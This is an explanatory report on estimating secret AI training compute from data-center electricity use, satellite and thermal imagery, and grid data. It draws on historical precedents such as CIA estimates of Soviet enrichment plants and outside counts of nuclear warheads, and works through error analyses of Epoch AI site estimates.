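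Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night-time lights to test whether autocracies overstate their GDP growth. If all governments reported honestly, the same increase in lights should go with about the same increase in reported GDP, but the increase in reported GDP was larger in autocracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%.

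This inference assumes that lights and true output are related in the same way in democracies and autocracies. But an autocracy could have more heavy industry, or spend less on street lighting, and so produce more for each extra bit of light. Martínez tested many such explanations and found that they did not remove the gap. Without misreporting, it is also harder to explain why the gap was missing in countries poor enough for the World Bank's cheapest loans, whose governments have a reason not to look richer, and why it appeared after countries passed the income limit.

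The satellites also measured light crudely. They recorded brightness on a scale from 0 to 63, so a city center already at 63 could not appear any brighter as it grew, and light from one place spilled into neighboring areas. These errors partly average out across many countries, so the 35% is more believable as an average than as a correction to any one country's figures. No one has checked the estimate directly, because no autocracy has let outsiders inspect its accounts.

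### Uranium in the Urals

The nearest precedent for estimating secret AI training from electricity is a CIA estimate from 1959. The Soviet Union had a plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, in the Urals, that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons by gaseous diffusion. This process pumps uranium gas through a long series of barriers, and the pumps need enormous amounts of power. A given plant's output is proportional to the power it uses, so the CIA wanted to know how much power the plant was receiving.

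Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how a CIA colleague, Charles Reeves, worked it out. Reeves had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston. In August 1958 he found a magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid, with a diagram of power stations and transmission lines on the wall. Soviet censors had taped over the names and the meters.

Reeves recognized one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm because the lines leaving it matched a drawing in a Soviet trade journal. British visitors had counted five generators at one power station and eight at another, and their counts matched the dots on two more panels. He filled in the rest using 103 articles from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs from camera balloons that had drifted over the region. One book gave the length of a new line "to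 Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance from the start of the line and found that it ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and the pictures indicated that his estimate was about 10% too high. That would put the true figure at around 910 megawatts, well within his range. This check was also an estimate from photographs, but it did not rely on the censored photograph. Clouds covered the plutonium plant at Kyshtym that day, so his estimate of 150 megawatts there, give or take 30%, went unchecked.

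But the United States wanted to know how much uranium the plant was producing, which was much harder to estimate. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, American analysts had reasonably accurate figures by 1965 for the power used by Soviet diffusion plants, but their estimates of the plants' output were very uncertain. This was because they didn't know how efficient the machines were and couldn't work it out from photographs of the outside of a building.

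Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that the plant's capacity rose from 0.9 million units of enrichment work a year at the end of 1957 to about 1.8 million in 1962, after the Soviets had upgraded the machines. Someone who knew the plant's exact power supply in 1959 could still have been wrong about its output by a factor of two, depending on how far the upgrade had got.

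The Soviets were also moving to centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning the gas very fast and use only a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion does. A pilot centrifuge plant had opened in 1957 at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site Reeves was studying. In a 1964 estimate, US intelligence judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large. According to Bukharin, a full-scale centrifuge plant was already running at the site that year, though Podvig says it opened in stages from 1964 to 1966. By 1971, centrifuges there provided almost four times as much capacity as diffusion did.

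Moscow encouraged the mistake by keeping quiet. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet program, went home and patented a centrifuge design in the West. Soviet officials considered the design theirs but did not object, because a complaint would have revealed that they were using it. The Soviets had also limited physical signals from the start, building their first plutonium complex beside a lake partly to avoid needing cooling towers, whose steam could have given it away.

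New generations of AI chips also change the ratio of output to power. But chipmakers publish the speed and power use of their products, so a nowcaster who can identify the chips in a building can estimate the ratio, an advantage the CIA did not have.

American scientists could calibrate their estimates of the bombs themselves by comparing radioactive debris from Soviet atmospheric tests with debris from American tests of known designs. They learned a good deal this way about the size, materials and efficiency of Soviet weapons. Debris became scarce after a 1963 treaty moved testing underground. In 1965, according to Bukharin, American estimates of Soviet weapon technology rested almost entirely on tests up to 1962 and on extrapolation from them.

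### Counting warheads

In 1984 two American researchers, Tom Cochran and Bill Arkin, published an estimate of the size of the US nuclear arsenal, which was secret. According to Ploughshares Fund's *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts*, alarmed officials called them in to ask where they had got the number. Robert Norris, Hans Kristensen and others kept up the count for decades. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) lists the sources as budget documents, treaty disclosures, freedom of information requests and satellite images.

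In May 2010, a US government fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, put the stockpile at 5,113 warheads as of September 30, 2009. Korda reports that Kristensen and Norris had just settled on an estimate of 5,100, 13 fewer, and were about to publish it. The estimate they had already published in February 2009 is a fairer test. Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* compares it with the official number and shows that it was off by 87 warheads, or less than 2%.

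The US government had published a lot about its nuclear stockpile without giving its size, which helped researchers estimate it. In 2004 the government announced that it would cut the 2001 total "nearly in half", and in December 2007 it said that it had done so. Anyone with a good figure for 2001 could therefore get close to the new total by halving it. The 2001 total, later declassified, was 10,526 warheads, half of which is 5,263. The researchers still needed a good starting figure, and Norris said that they had been "pretty close all along". The government also released its totals for every year back to 1962, so others could check his claim against more than one year.

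Estimates of the Soviet arsenal were much worse. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said it had peaked at 45,000 warheads. This was 12,000 more than most people had believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, so the accepted figure had been about 27% too low. Mikhailov also put the stock of highly enriched uranium at more than 1,200 tons, over twice the common estimate. Podvig later reconstructed the history of each enrichment plant and reached a similar figure for total production, 1,250 tons, give or take 120.

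Outside researchers have since become better at finding weapons sites. In 2021 they identified three fields in northern China with room for 320 new missile silos, partly by looking for the inflatable domes that covered the construction work. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the finds. But researchers cannot work out the number of warheads from the number of silos alone, because some silos may be empty and a single missile can carry several warheads. China has not published a warhead total that would show how far off outside estimates are.

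## How does an outside measurement become an estimate of training compute?

An outsider who knows a data center's power can estimate the size of a training run there in three steps:

site power ÷ PUE = IT power

IT power ÷ power per installed chip = number of chips

number of chips × peak speed × utilization × share given to the run × duration = FLOP

The last line is an old formula with one addition, the share of the site's chips that the run uses. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described the old formula as one of two ways to estimate a model's training compute. Developers use it too. *EngGPT2* (2026) applies it to the developers' own logs to check that their small language model was below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

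The other way is to count the operations, which for a language model come to about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require a guess about utilization. But an outsider studying a secret run won't know the number of parameters or tokens.

### From site power to chips

Take a site with 300 megawatts of IT power, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. An outsider who knows only the site's total power first divides it by PUE to estimate IT power. A total of 390 megawatts and a PUE of 1.3 would give 300. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, which would give 325 and 279 megawatts. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports a higher industry average of 1.52, but that includes many older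 buildings, and new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower.

Mistaking total power for IT power would cause a bigger error. If the 300 megawatts were the total and the PUE were 1.4, the computers would have only 214 megawatts.

The second step requires the power per installed chip, which is much more than the chip itself draws. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 2,090 watts for a GB200, which is 1,833 watts for the chip and its part of the server, plus 14% for the other computing equipment in the building. The 14% is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for it is 0% to 35%. Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters leaves this allowance out, so an H100 counts as about 1,275 watts there and 1,453 watts in the newer documentation.

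300,000,000 watts ÷ 2,090 watts ≈ 144,000 chips

This assumes that the outsider has identified the chips. The same power would run about 206,000 H100s, but the site would then have little more than half the computing capacity. When no one has said which chips a building contains, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a module that holds two of these chips, so a reader who confuses the two could double or halve the count.

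The 2,090 watts is based on the equipment's rated power, so it suits a site's capacity but not a meter reading. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements of one eight-chip server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from larger systems. Even in demanding training, the servers drew on average no more than 76% of their rated 10.2 kilowatts. If GB200 servers behave the same way, a site whose computers actually draw 300 megawatts would hold about 189,000 chips, almost a third more than the 2,090-watt figure gives.

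### From chips to FLOP

Nvidia lists the 8-bit speed of a rack of 72 GB200 chips as 720 petaFLOP per second, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each chip. But that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and as far as Epoch AI knows the largest training runs don't use it. Without sparsity, each chip runs at half that speed, 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is 2.53 times as fast as an H100. The site therefore has about 363,000 H100-equivalents, with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

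Suppose all of them work on one training run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 30% utilization:

7.2 × 10²⁰ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That would be more than three times the size of Grok 4's training run.

The peak speed comes from a data sheet, but the 30% utilization is a guess. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs, though it has also called the utilization data poor. Some recent measurements are lower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 20% over two weeks on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, the average was 25%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Utilization in training EngGPT2 averaged 21% and peaked at 31%.

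Even people with full access can get this number wrong. One job that Pedersen and colleagues examined had a reported utilization of 54%, but counters on the chips showed 26%. The software had counted about three times as many operations as the model performed.

Utilization also depends on which peak speed one divides by. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) calculates from the same data sheet that a GB200's 16-bit peak is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, half its 8-bit peak. A chip running at 30% of its 16-bit peak is therefore at 15% of its 8-bit peak. In a run on 6,144 GB200s, Pedersen and colleagues saw engineers switch from a mixture of number formats to 16-bit alone. The actual speed stayed about the same, but utilization rose because it was now measured against a lower peak. An outsider who takes a utilization figure from one source and a peak speed from another should therefore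 check that the utilization was calculated from that peak.

Using actual speeds avoids this problem. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an Nvidia report, gives several such speeds for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

| Training | Chip | Trillion FLOP per second, per chip | Share of 8-bit peak |
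|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed for the 300-megawatt site | GB200 | 1,500 | 30% |
| Nvidia benchmark, 8-bit | GB200 | 1,048 | 21% |
| Nvidia benchmark, 16-bit | GB200 | 857 | 17% |
| Nvidia benchmark, 8-bit | H100 | 368 | 19% |
| Average of the 608 Nvidia jobs | H100 | 248 | 13% |

None of the measured speeds comes close to 30% of the 8-bit peak. The GB200 benchmarks also used only 256 chips and spread the work artificially evenly among them, conditions that are hard to match in practice. At the benchmark's 21%, the run would come to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The leading developers may have better software than Nvidia's, or models that suit the chips better, but they rarely publish the figures needed to check.

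Outsiders seldom know the duration either, and have almost no direct evidence about the share of a site that one run uses.

### Trying the formula on a known run

The startup Reflection AI has published enough about one of its models to try the formula. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The chips averaged 18% of that peak while the run was going, but only 77% of the time went into work that ended up in the final model. The job recovered from failures 103 times, a typical restart took about an hour, and the company used the cluster for something else for 1.7 days.

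6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.18 × 0.77 × 1.89 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the operation count is 6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴. The two estimates are within 10% of each other. Their agreement is a weaker check than it looks, because Reflection also used an operation count to calculate its utilization.

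An outsider who knew the number of chips and the exact dates, but assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their 8-bit peak without interruption, would have greatly overestimated the training compute. If the GB300's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, as on the GB200, the estimate would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost five times too high. Reflection trained mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 9% of the 8-bit peak, and lost almost a quarter of the time to interruptions.

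Part of this was due to inexperience, as Beam was the company's first openly released model. After a round of fixes, the productive share of the time rose to 92% for the last fifth of the run. Still, the error came entirely from utilization and lost time, which no satellite image or power bill would show.

### Adding up the errors

The 300-megawatt calculation gave a single number, but most of its inputs should be ranges. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, their errors are easiest to express as factors, such as "within a factor of two either way", and to combine using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add.

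The table gives each input a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value. The first range has some evidence behind it, since Epoch AI finds that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | 80% interval | Middle value | Error factor | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 214–420 MW | 300 MW | 1.4 | 7% |
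| Utilization | 20–45% | 30% | 1.5 | 10% |
| Duration | 60–180 days | 104 days | 1.7 | 18% |
| Share given to the run | 10–80% | 28% | 2.8 | 65% |

Each middle value is the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. For example, 28% is 2.8 times the bottom of its range, and the top is 2.8 times 28%. Putting the middle values into the formula gives about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the earlier answer, mainly because the calculation no longer assumes that the run uses the whole site.

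To find the error in the total, take the base-10 logarithm of each error factor, square it and add up the squares:

0.146² + 0.176² + 0.239² + 0.452² ≈ 0.31

The square root is 0.56, and 10 to the power of 0.56 is about 3.6. So the 80% interval runs from 5.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.6 to 5.5 × 10²⁶ × 3.6, or roughly 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That range extends from less than a third of the compute in Grok 4's training run to four times as much.

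Almost two-thirds of the variance comes from the share of the chips that the run uses. A perfect power meter at the site would reduce the error factor only from 3.6 to 3.5, while a reliable tip that the run was using between 40% and 80% of the chips would reduce it to 2.3. Power is the input that outsiders are best able to measure, but they have few ways of learning the share.

The assumption that errors in share and duration are independent may be wrong. A developer can do the same amount of training with half as many chips for twice as long, in which case the errors partly cancel. With a correlation of −0.5 between them, the total error factor would be 2.8. But a company's most ambitious runs may both take up most of a site and last longest, and a correlation of +0.5 would raise the factor to 4.5.

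The method also gives about a 6% chance that the run used more than 100% of the site, which is impossible, so the top of the estimated range is slightly too high. The measured speeds suggest that the utilization range is too high as well. Changing it to 10–30% would lower the central estimate to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even so, a factor of 3.6 is probably too optimistic for a secret run. When an estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges for hardware and training time, as in its example of GPT-4, Epoch AI usually labels it "Speculative" and gives it a 90% range of about 31 times in either direction. The 90% range for the 300-megawatt site would be narrower, about five times in either direction, because that example assumes the outsider has found the right building, identified the chips and established that the whole run took place there.

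### How this differs from an economic nowcast

The coefficient of 0.97 in the bridge equation for business investment came from 40 years of data on construction spending and investment. The power-to-FLOP formula has no coefficients to estimate from data. It multiplies its inputs, so if a site turns out to have 10% more power than expected, the estimate rises by 10%.

This approach has advantages when there is little historical data. An analyst can add a new chip as soon as its maker publishes a data sheet. A regression of compute on power, fitted when most data centers used H100s, would have underestimated compute at the first GB200 sites until enough of them had opened to change the coefficient. An analyst can also trace a bad estimate to the input that caused it.

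But a regression can correct for a consistent bias even if no one notices it. If the construction figures always ran 20% too low, the coefficient would come out higher, and the nowcasts would be just as good. The power-to-FLOP formula has no such correction. If analysts assume 30% utilization when the usual figure is 18%, all their estimates will be 1.7 times too high. Adding up more sites won't help, since every site's estimate contains the same error.

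The New York Fed can calculate its model's typical error by comparing old nowcasts with official GDP. But Epoch AI has no official figures for most of what it estimates, so it sets its error ranges from technical specifications, company statements and judgment. It calls its range for Google DeepMind's share of Google's compute in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

Past data can improve some steps in the chain. Epoch AI has adjusted its method for estimating IT power after comparing its results with sites where it had better information, and disclosed runs could be used to adjust utilization estimates in the same way. But Beam's pretraining took about 1/150 as much compute as Grok 4's training, so it may be a poor guide to the runs that outsiders most want to measure.

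## What do electricity use and satellite images reveal?

Outsiders almost never see a data center's electricity meter, so they estimate its power from the equipment around it. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers relies largely on this method. The database covered 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI.

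### Finding the buildings

The search for data centers usually starts with text and then moves to satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases as its sources. For example, the researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. They then found a large patch of freshly cleared land in satellite images of Madison County, and recognized the buildings on it because they had already identified a similar Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by chance, coming across Amazon and Microsoft sites in an Ohio business park while looking for one of the buildings in Meta's Prometheus project there.

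From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI looks for three kinds of equipment together:

- cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top;
- backup generators, usually diesel, standing in a row along the building;
- a substation, which in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

These marks help confirm a suspicion but are less useful for searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that the buildings may be too generic for an analyst to find without already knowing roughly where they are. Substations also vary, and in China and the Gulf they are often indoors.

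Permits can provide details that the images don't show. An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute, and the permit lists their number and size. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site at peak demand, so the generators' total capacity suggests how much power the site will use. But Epoch AI has found that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than that.

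Satellite images are most useful for tracking construction. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten meters across, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

The Federation of American Scientists used both kinds to check Khazna's announcements about a data center it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken on April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April its date for the first phase was December 2026.

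Epoch AI's forecasts have also sometimes been too early. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2, xAI's second large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, would pass 1 gigawatt of total power in February 2026. Epoch AI's later timeline puts the site's IT power at 490 megawatts in early April and 946 megawatts in mid-June, so its total power probably passed 1 gigawatt two to four months later than forecast.

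### From fans to megawatts

To turn a picture of fans into an estimate of power, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions to them. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit that blows air over its coils, and the model estimates its capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers, which cool water by letting some of it evaporate, have fewer and much larger fans and need a separate model. The diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit also help. Two formulas do the rest:

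IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Peak PUE, the PUE at full capacity, tends to be a little higher than a site's annual average because cooling takes more power on hot days.

Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers in a satellite image of Colossus 2 from September 8, 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, these could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts per chiller. The research firm SemiAnalysis had counted 119 in August and also estimated about 200 megawatts.

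The following spring, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, disclosed the actual figures in its filing to go public. The first cluster at the site had about 110,000 GB200 chips and used about 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total IT power of 239 megawatts. On that reading, the chillers visible in September had about 16% less capacity than the computers needed, though workers may have added more before the cluster started up in October.

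### Checks and failures

Epoch AI's closest match is for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model put their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton is 4,396 watts:

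144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The model's estimate of cooling capacity was off by less than 1%, but the test did not cover the power of the computers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts this IT power at 79 megawatts for each of the site's three buildings. Someone who took the cooling capacity as the IT power would have overestimated it by a factor of 2.7. Google may have installed spare cooling towers, or it may run them well below their rating.

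Epoch AI has a measured cooling capacity for only two sites, and its model's estimates were nearly perfect for both. For other sites, it had to compare the model with another estimate, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of these reference values. That range probably understates the model's error, because the largest errors were bigger before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference values. Epoch AI is more cautious when it uses its usual error factor of 1.4 for IT power. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment.

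Comparing several sources can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some from reported figures and others from its models of cooling and chips. The estimates run from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Their agreement is reassuring if the sources are independent, but a reported power figure and a reported number of chips could both come from the same company plan, and both would be wrong if the plan changed.

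The model's worst known failure was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers knew something was wrong because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The same mistake at a smaller site could have produced a believable estimate.

Even when the range is wide, counting cooling units can expose an exaggeration. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested about 350 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2, which was supposed to have reached 1 gigawatt. By June the site had grown a great deal, and Epoch AI estimated its IT power at about 850 megawatts from the cooling and 900 megawatts from the gas turbines that supply it. The figure based on SpaceX's filing was 946 megawatts. The estimates agree well with that figure,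 but this was not a blind test because the researchers had the filing when they made the comparison.

### How much of the world's compute is in the database?

When Epoch AI launched the database on November 4, 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, a share Epoch AI put at about 15%. Coverage had reached 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

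On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% credible interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is estimated from chip sales. The world would have about 1.3 times as much AI compute as the database contains if coverage were 79%, and 3.3 times as much if it were 30%. Coverage rose only two percentage points after September, although Epoch AI added about ten sites. The world's stock of chips keeps growing, and the biggest and best-known sites were probably among the first Epoch AI found.

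Some of the missing compute is in data centers below 100 megawatts, which attract less news coverage and can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. There are many of them, so their combined compute could be large. Epoch AI also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

Amazon's standard data center is harder to assess with the model because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space. A developer that wanted to hide could still choose such a design and accept the extra cost.

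Coverage is weakest where authorities publish few permits. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, shows only three of its 86 sites in China and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). Their own estimate, based on more than 1,000 facilities of all kinds, is over 24 gigawatts. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of that capacity. It is a private company, so it has no stock-market filings, and it rents nearly all its data centers, so few of them carry its name.

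### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. For Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from commercial satellite images and public documents in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They ruled out the North zone because it had far less cooling. One building there had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the one beside it had no visible cooling. Modern AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so buildings with so little cooling probably do not contain many. Four buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

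The images also gave some evidence that the equipment was running. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and others showed colored "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because satellites often record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade is in a different place in each color. Three of the four buildings showed such signs by August 2026. A local government notice from September suggested that construction of the fourth building was finished, and Cottier and Bye expected the building to start up by December.

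The images did not show which chips the buildings held, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held whatever Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. For the three working buildings, this gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s in total (90% credible interval: 36,000 to 141,000). As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have taken 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which seems reasonable for one of the country's largest sites. But they took the total number sold from the same sales estimates they had used to infer the chip types, so an error in those estimates could affect both.

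The share of each building in use is also a guess. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists a total of 216 megawatts for the four buildings, not 286, and counts 170 megawatts as operating. The 70-megawatt difference seems to come from the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding district, about 76%, which Epoch AI applies to each building. That average may not fit Huawei's campus, which could be nearly full even if neighboring campuses are half empty.

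According to Epoch AI, Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Colossus 2, which uses recent Nvidia chips, has about 1,180. An analyst who assumed that Huawei had filled Horinger with the same chips would have overestimated its compute by a factor of about 2.5.

Even so, the estimate is precise enough to compare Horinger with the largest American sites. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's compute at the central estimate, and about eight times at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that China has a single site comparable to the largest American ones.

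### Capacity is not use

The megawatt figures in the database show the most power a site's computers could use. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance. The 96 sites have a total capacity of 19.6 gigawatts including overheads, so by that estimate they would use about 12 to 16 gigawatts on average.

An ordinary satellite image does little to narrow that range. It may show that a fan is turning but not how fast. Once a building is finished, little changes from one image to the next, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that cars in the parking lot show only that some staff are probably there. The Federation therefore considers such images better for tracking construction than activity.

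Images also don't reliably show when computers started running. Epoch AI treated the first building in Omaha as operational in April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. For the fourth building at Horinger, it allowed three months after construction to install servers. These rules are sensible, but the largest training runs take about three or four months, so an error of that length could span a whole run.

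A site's user may also be unknown. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this "speculative". Colossus 2 has three known users (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor), but the site's total power does not show each one's share.

### Seeing heat

A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it can show whether a machine is running. In Memphis, this helped settle a dispute about the gas turbines that xAI had brought in to generate electricity for Colossus 1, its first data center in the city. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) arranged a flight over the site on April 9, 2025, and photographed 35 turbines, more than twice the number previously disclosed, according to its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The mayor, Paul Young, said that xAI was running only 15 of them.

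SELC then sent up a second flight with a thermal camera. SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reported that the images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat. The ordinary photographs showed how many turbines there were, but it took thermal images to show that the mayor was wrong about how many were running.

Journalists repeated the exercise in January 2026 at Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, where xAI had 27 turbines to power Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported that 15 were running. Floodlight's reporter flew a rented thermal drone from the backyard of a house across the street, with the owner's permission. Three outside experts examined the images, according to Gillies's *Inside the reporting*, and emails between xAI's consultants and the state regulator confirmed the total of 27.

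A count like this can support a rough estimate of power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* gives the combined capacity of the 27 turbines as 495 megawatts. If the 15 running were of average size and at full output, they were producing:

495 × 15 ÷ 27 = 275 megawatts

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts of IT power that month, which implies a total of about 335 megawatts at Epoch's usual PUE of 1.4. A site using 275 of those 335 megawatts would be at 82% of capacity, close to the top of the normal range. This is encouraging, but the turbines at Southaven differ in size by about a factor of two, and a hot exhaust stack does not show how much power a turbine is producing. The drone flight also captured only one moment, and the drone collected no data for nearly a week before it because of a winter storm.

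Satellites can also take thermal images, which don't require a neighbor's cooperation. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. The company says the image distinguishes active chillers and transformers from dormant ones. SatVu sells such images, so it has an interest in making them sound useful, and an image of which equipment is warm doesn't directly measure how many megawatts the site uses. SatVu launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026. More frequent images could at least show when part of a site starts up or goes idle, which ordinary images don't show.

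### What the grid can show

Utilities know how much electricity each large customer uses, but they seldom publish it. Memphis's city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, has been unusually open about Colossus 1. In July 2024 it released a satellite image marked with two substations, an existing one of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. A third later appeared that was about the same size as the second, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's May 2025 announcement supports that guess. It said that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 142 of them through the second substation, and that the utility was building another to supply 150 more.

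These round numbers look like supply limits rather than meter readings. They are still more precise than the estimate based on Colossus 1's cooling equipment, which the Federation of American Scientists gives as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts.

Official electricity statistics in the United States are prompt or detailed, but not both. The Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy data, publishes hourly electricity demand, usually within a day, but only for whole grid areas. Colossus 1 is in Memphis, part of the area run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, where demand has peaked above 35,000 megawatts. The data center's 300 megawatts from the grid is less than 1% of that peak, and the change in demand from slightly colder weather could easily obscure it.

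The agency breaks down electricity sales by homes, businesses and factories, but not by individual customer. Monthly figures take about two months to appear, and the full annual survey of utilities comes out in the autumn of the following year. A new data center might show up as a jump in a small utility's commercial sales, long after a training run had finished. Distinguishing training from other computing would require much more detailed readings from the site itself.

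A data center that generates its own power does not leave even this evidence. According to Cleanview, Colossus 2 had no utility power in mid-May 2026 and ran entirely on gas turbines at Southaven. It was then one of the largest AI data centers in the world, but the local utility's sales figures would not have included its computers' demand. Other data centers may do the same. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all their power off the grid.

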